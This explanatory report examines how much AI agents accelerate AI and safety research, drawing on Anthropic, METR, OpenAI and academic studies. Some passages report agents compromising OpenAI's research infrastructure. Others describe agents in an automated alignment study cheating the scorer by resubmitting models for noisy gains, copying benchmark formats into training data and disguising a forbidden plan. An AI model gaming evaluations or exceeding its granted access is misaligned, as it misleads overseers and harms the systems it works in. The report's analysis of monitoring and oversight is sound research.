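In September 2026, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company used Slack messages and other work records to rate the work on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Claude "leads" 26% of the work (a rating of 4), up from less than 1% in February, but none of the work is fully autonomous. More than 90% is rated 3 or above, so at least 64% is rated 3, which means people direct the agent closely.

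The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly. Both accounts give a total without breaking it down by kind of work. If experiment code were half of all the work and Claude led half of that, the total would be 25% even if Claude led none of the debugging, infrastructure or analysis work.

### METR's reviews

In May 2026, METR reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated research with Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models. The report relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

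METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because other evidence, including its own evaluations, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields. The review came before *When AI builds itself* and the index, so METR was not endorsing or rejecting either.

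METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on a later, longer investigation, in which METR studied internal data and interviewed staff over eleven weeks. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and METR attributes roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI. Other measures of the gain at Anthropic are much higher.

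| Measure | Size | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in models' benchmark scores since October 2025, against the earlier rate | 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Covers tasks that are easy to verify |
| Research staff's estimate of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times (median of 130 people) | People tend to overestimate the gain |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times | Counts lines, not their value |
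| Staff's estimates in Slack polls, October 2026 | About 12 times | Quick answers to informal polls |

The Slack figure comes from The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considers those polls very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if each line is as good as before, eight times as much code implies that researchers are more than twice as productive, but some of his colleagues disagree. METR (2026) surveyed people about how much AI adds to their work, and its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects that its staff had in mind earlier findings that people overestimate the gain.

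METR's most relevant finding for engineering is that research at Anthropic advances mainly with AI as an assistant rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. One of these, according to his statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), is that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

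Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. METR's judgement is still more independent than a company's choice of examples, and METR (2026) warns that reports of AI's contributions to research tend to favour successes.

### Two rejected papers

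In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) published everything they could about two complete projects. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was built to handle. For each project, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPUs and internet access. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

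The agent did the engineering almost entirely alone. It repaired GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments. When four rented machines kept restarting, it traced the fault to a missing system directory. When its main result seemed to reverse on a second model, it rechecked the statistics and found an error. The only problem it couldn't solve was a bug in OpenClaw, the agent program, which the team patched. Beforehand, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agent to get stuck on errors it couldn't resolve.

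Both papers failed anyway, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agent tested promising ideas on small or hand-picked datasets and dropped them when the first results were poor. On the personas project, it planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Its own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agent answered its criticism by adding caveats rather than redesigning the experiments. It finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

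The study covered only two projects, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The engineering result also depends on what the agent chose to build, and a small dataset takes less engineering than the experiment a demanding reviewer would want. The largest tests in the personas project used three GPUs, so the study provides little evidence about distributed training.

Anthropic's agents did much better when they studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one, a problem where progress could be scored. In about a week, two researchers recovered 23% of the gap between weak supervision and training on correct answers. The agents designed every experiment themselves and recovered 97% in 800 combined hours. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The difference between the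 two studies supports the feedback explanation, because both asked agents to design their own experiments, but only Anthropic's agents could measure how close they were to the goal.

### Comparison with the benchmarks

*Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports an Anthropic study of how scientists outside the companies use Claude. The study covered research sessions from August and September 2026, including 78,000 in Claude Code, and compared the tasks in them with how researchers usually spend their time.

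| Task | Share of researchers' time | Share of Claude Code research sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 48.1% |
| Data collection | 28.6% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 2.1% |

The scientists came from many fields, and only 15.2% of the Claude Code sessions were by AI and machine-learning researchers. Data collection often means laboratory work that a coding agent can't do. The gap between analysis and ideas is harder to explain by the mix of fields, and it matches OpenAI's token data.

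Daily use and tests mostly agree where both have evidence.

| Kind of work | Results in tests | Evidence from daily use |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment code | Strong on standard tasks | Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 |
| Data analysis | Code that runs, with frequent silent errors | Heavy use, but no measure of correctness |
| Debugging | Strong on single bugs, weaker on silent or overlapping ones | Quick fixes for crashes, but no figures for silent bugs |
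| Monitoring runs | Little evidence | Growing use at OpenAI, but no success rate |
| Infrastructure | Mixed, and untested on very large runs | Fewer requests for help at OpenAI, and a fast diagnosis at Anthropic |
| Planning and judging results | Weak | Minimal use at OpenAI, and two rejected papers |

The companies' figures don't separate out reinforcement-learning pipelines or interpretability tools, so daily use can't confirm or contradict the benchmarks on those.

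The evidence on infrastructure work appears to conflict. The best agent in *MLOps-Bench* completed only 31.2% of the tasks, yet OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes agents that resolve infrastructure problems which used to need a specialist. The difference is probably due in part to the benchmark's older models. The work also differs, since most *MLOps-Bench* tasks require a change to a codebase that must pass every test, while a researcher who asks for support usually has a job that won't run and will know at once when it does.

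An agent inside a company can also read private code, logs and perhaps the answers to earlier questions, which fits the missing-context explanation. A new engineer with the same access and a few hours could answer many of these questions too.

Anthropic's crash was unusually easy to investigate because tens of thousands of jobs were failing, so the agent could try a setting and soon see whether it mattered. Meta's engineers did not have that many examples when 32 weights out of two trillion jumped in a single training run. Daily use therefore provides good evidence about obvious faults that are easy to repeat, but almost none about rare, silent faults in very large runs. A list of all infrastructure incidents over several months, with the type of fault, the time to a fix and the cases in which the agent failed, would provide that evidence, but neither company has published one.

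Agents with access to a cluster can also damage it. OpenAI temporarily shut down its container service for training on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with significant new restrictions, and the computing used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows to comply.

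## Which engineering in safety research stays a bottleneck longest

An agent that can diagnose a crash in two hours saves a safety group time only if crashes were delaying its work. Safety projects need very different kinds of engineering, so the same agent can cut one project from weeks to days but barely shorten another.

### What each kind of research needs

| Kind of research | Example | Main engineering | What agents still do badly |
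|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box evaluation, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs | Count how often a model agrees with false statements | Harness, judge model, analysis | Noticing that the scorer is wrong |
| Fine-tuned models built to show a fault ("model organisms") | Train a model to flatter people | Dataset, training script, sweep | Noticing that a run used the wrong data or checkpoint |
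| Interpretability | Find out what the flattery training changed inside the model | Hooks, storage, SAEs or probes | Interpreting their own test results |
| Safety interventions during reinforcement learning | Reward the model for correcting errors | Generation, scoring and training software, sandboxes | Finding silent faults and designing rewards |
| Tests on frontier-scale models | Repeat any of these on a model the size of GPT-6 Astra | Distributed training, a company's private systems | Unknown, because there is almost no public evidence |

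Black-box evaluation needs the least infrastructure, since a researcher can send questions to a company's model over the internet. Model organisms are usually small enough for one or a few GPUs. Reinforcement learning needs several programs that work together. Tests on frontier-scale models also need permission from one of the few companies that have them, since engineering skill can't get an outsider access to the weights.

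### Amdahl's law on an example project

Suppose the flattery researcher's attempt to undo the damage with reinforcement learning would take her 50 working days by hand. Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed-up of a whole job when its parts speed up by different amounts:

overall speed-up = 1 / Σ (share of the original time / speed-up of that part)

The shares and speed-ups below are illustrative, not measured.

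| Work | Share of time | Days by hand | Speed-up from agents | Days with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 20% | 10 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Evaluation harness | 20% | 10 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Sweeps | 20% | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Debugging the reinforcement learning | 40% | 20 | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| Whole project | 100% | 50 | 2.7 | 18.8 |

Three of the four parts go at least four times faster, but debugging goes only 1.5 times faster, so the whole project goes only about 2.7 times faster. Debugging's share of the time rises from 40% to 71%. If agents did the other three parts instantly, the project would still take 13.3 days. Doubling the debugging speed-up to 3, with no other improvement, would cut the project to 12.2 days.

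OpenAI also expects the least automatable tasks in its own research to take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It adds that computing power may matter more as other limits ease. In the example, if eight of the 20 debugging days were spent waiting for training runs, an agent that did everything else instantly would speed up debugging by only 2.5 times, unless it also needed fewer or shorter runs.

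A project without reinforcement learning speeds up much more. A black-box evaluation with its work split evenly between harness and analysis would go 6.7 times faster at the same rates. If safety groups choose projects partly by how quickly they can finish them, agents may shift research towards evaluations, even where an intervention during training would be more useful.

### Projects that already suit agents

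The best evidence of what agents can do for safety research comes from a project with almost no infrastructure work. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that looked for training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception, giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and sycophancy, which includes agreeing with users' errors.

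Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, wrote the code and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 GPU. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results. The agents continued for up to 48 hours.

For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

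share closed = (trained score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 80% would close half the gap to 100%. The program combined results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which scores uneven results lower than an ordinary average does. For example, closing 50%, 50% and 2% of three gaps gives 17% instead of 34%. The program also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

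For all ten faults, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the faults. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents, because the people couldn't test or revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it somewhat, as it does the top score in any sweep. A more useful finding is that agents did no better when they started from a human idea, which suggests that a lack of good ideas didn't limit them on these problems.

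People had already done the difficult engineering by choosing and validating the benchmarks, building the scoring program and putting the hidden test data where the agents couldn't reach it. The agents' part had quick feedback and a strict check, and it never needed a second GPU. If each method had taken 12 hours to train, five agents with 48 hours each could have tried at most 20 methods between them. Chen and colleagues warn that harder faults may appear only when a model works as an agent for days, so alignment could progress more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

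Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic case, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early checkpoint of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions and raised the checkpoint's score in simulated conversations to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet could change only the training data, so the result is little evidence of whether an agent could build or repair the training system. They also didn't test whether the gains would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

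A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted a model it had already scored to try for a higher score from noise. A fresh evaluation of the winning model would remove most of that advantage. Other agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan, both of which are harder to catch with statistics.

### Services that remove the work

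A managed service can make some engineering unnecessary, whether or not an agent could have done it. Normally, a researcher who trains a large model has to find GPUs, split the model across them and recover from failures. According to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, even with a library that handles the splitting, she has to request the machines and manage complicated configuration files.

Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, takes over these jobs. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes four functions that the researcher calls from her own program. In the flattery project, they would work as follows:

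1. `sample` generates eight answers to each question on the company's GPUs.
2. Her own code scores the answers and computes their advantages.
3. `forward_backward` computes the gradients.
4. `optim_step` updates the weights.
5. `save_state` saves the training state when she asks for it.

A researcher using Thinking Machines' Tinker API, a service for training models, can switch to a larger model by changing its name in the code. The available models have from 4 billion to a trillion weights. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was an early user and trained a 32-billion-weight model on AI control tasks, which test ways to stay safe even if a model is trying to cause harm. Redwood's *The Thinking Machines Tinker API is good news for AI control* predicts that the service will make reinforcement-learning experiments substantially easier and lead to more safety papers that use them on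 big models.

If five of the 20 debugging days in the example would have been spent dealing with GPUs and failed machines, removing those five days would shorten the project from 18.8 days to 15.5. Raising the agents' speed-up on debugging from 1.5x to 2x would save the same amount of time.

The other 15 days are harder to remove. The researcher still writes the rewards and the loss, so she can reward the wrong phrase, mask the wrong tokens or average the loss incorrectly. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledged at launch that good results require getting many details right, and it publishes working examples for people and coding agents to copy. The service used LoRA at launch, so it didn't suit experiments that depend on changing the model's original weights.

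Agents can take on some of this remaining work. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a company's own example of its model Inkling 2 Small fine-tuning another model, Qwen3.5-4B. Inkling wrote the evaluation, prepared the data, compared training methods and fixed its mistakes in 4 hours and 17 minutes, for $426. The company says the result had about 15% lower prediction error on unseen data than the original model. That is a fairly easy target, because fine-tuning on suitable data usually lowers the error on similar data.

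For interpretability, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives researchers free remote access to the internals of large open models. It is a project of Northeastern University and a US supercomputing centre. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama-3.1-405B among the hosted models. In a 16-bit format, that model's weights take up 810 gigabytes, so just loading them requires at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs.

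NDIF's *The Fabric* explains how researchers share a large model. The model stays loaded, and researchers send it small experiments, some lasting a fraction of a second. They write the experiments with the nnsight library, test them locally on a small model, and then run the same code on the large one. NDIF's free computing is only for researchers with a US affiliation or collaborator, but anyone can use the software on their own machines.

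Remote access works best when the result sent back is small, such as a measure of how much one change to a layer alters the output. Training an SAE needs far more data, and moving the 8.2 terabytes of activations from the earlier example over a one-gigabit connection would take about 18 hours. Neither service helps with closed models. A researcher using remote access can also still put a hook on the wrong layer without noticing.

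### Restrictions that add work

Security measures can add engineering work. The restrictions of July 2026 forced OpenAI's teams to rebuild their reinforcement-learning workflows. Their computing use fell, but the fall is a poor measure of the extra work because OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing for experiments with Astra-class models went to runs intended to test the new safety and security measures.

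On 7 August, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI required researchers to run it in more secure environments. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class work fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. By those figures, Astra-class work had used about a quarter of the total allocation, and the total fell by about 2%.

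The GPUs stayed busy because researchers found other uses for them, but a safety researcher studying a fault that only Astra has can't switch to another model as easily. These restrictions therefore cause the longest delays in tests on the strongest models, where safety evidence is especially valuable. They may also slow agents down, since diagnosing cluster faults quickly requires access that a security team wants to limit. The restrictions may still be justified, but a forecast based only on agents' skill would leave out the delays they cause.

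### Three views of what happens next

Some people expect agents to overcome all the engineering bottlenecks soon, and recent progress gives them good reasons. Agents have quickly become better at finding OpenAI's own research bugs, and Claude Opus 5.5 matched human-built systems throughout *Singularity-Bench*. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that public models are quickly getting better at this work and that the improvement is becoming harder to measure. The Indian Express reports that METR also saw no sign at Anthropic of significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress in capabilities. Sceptics have a poor recent record too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to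 1.3 this year, while METR estimates a factor of about two.

Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see which ones METR considered. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Progress in capabilities research may not carry over to safety research, because a company can measure capabilities with benchmarks and has far more computing power than an academic safety group.

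An observation by Leo Gao, first author on OpenAI's paper on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), suggests that debugging will remain a large share of the work even as agents improve. He remarks that researchers who do new work always seem to spend most of their time fixing things. A beginner struggles to install GPU software, while an expert can lose as much time to a deadlock in distributed training or a NaN halfway through a run. People who fix faults faster attempt bigger experiments, which have harder faults. This is one researcher's experience, and it doesn't mean that agents save no time, because the bigger experiments do get done. It also doesn't show how long agents will need human help with debugging, since a large gap in ability can close quickly.

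According to a second view, infrastructure will stay slow because of scale, hardware and private code. The argument is convincing for very large runs, where faults are expensive to reproduce. It is weakest on private code, because an agent inside a company can read that code, and Claude's two-hour diagnosis of Anthropic's crashing jobs shows how much that can help. Conventional software already handles most hardware failures, but not the rare fault that corrupts numbers without stopping the run. A shortage of computing makes such faults harder to deal with. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing that Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint. A safety team with a small share will find it hard to justify repeating a huge run just to check a result, although most safety projects never need a run that large.

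The third view is that checking agents' work will replace writing code as the bottleneck. Suppose the researcher in the 50-day project needs ten days to check the agents' work. The project then takes 28.8 days, and the speed-up falls from 2.7 to 1.7. If agents became twice as fast at everything else, the project would still take 19.4 days, and making them even faster could not bring it below ten.

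*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that if people skip the checking or do it badly, automated research could look convincing and still contain serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. This could happen even when no agent sabotages the work, and developers would then be confident that a model was safe when it wasn't. The paper argues that this is a particular danger in alignment because many important tasks have no clear criterion of success.

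Software can do much of the checking. Mint reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further automated review and passes only about 50 to people. That system looks for dangerous behaviour, not wrong experimental results. To test for engineering faults, an agent can write automatic checks on weights and tokens, which take little time to run.

To find out whether her judge model rewards honest correction or just a phrase that sounds like it, the researcher has to read transcripts herself and decide what she meant by flattery. The view that checking will stay the bottleneck longest therefore has the best support for most safety research. Among the projects that ordinary safety groups can run, reinforcement learning is likely to stay slow longest, because it combines long runs and faults that raise no error with a reward that people have to define and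 keep checking. For tests on frontier-scale models, infrastructure and access will probably delay researchers even longer.
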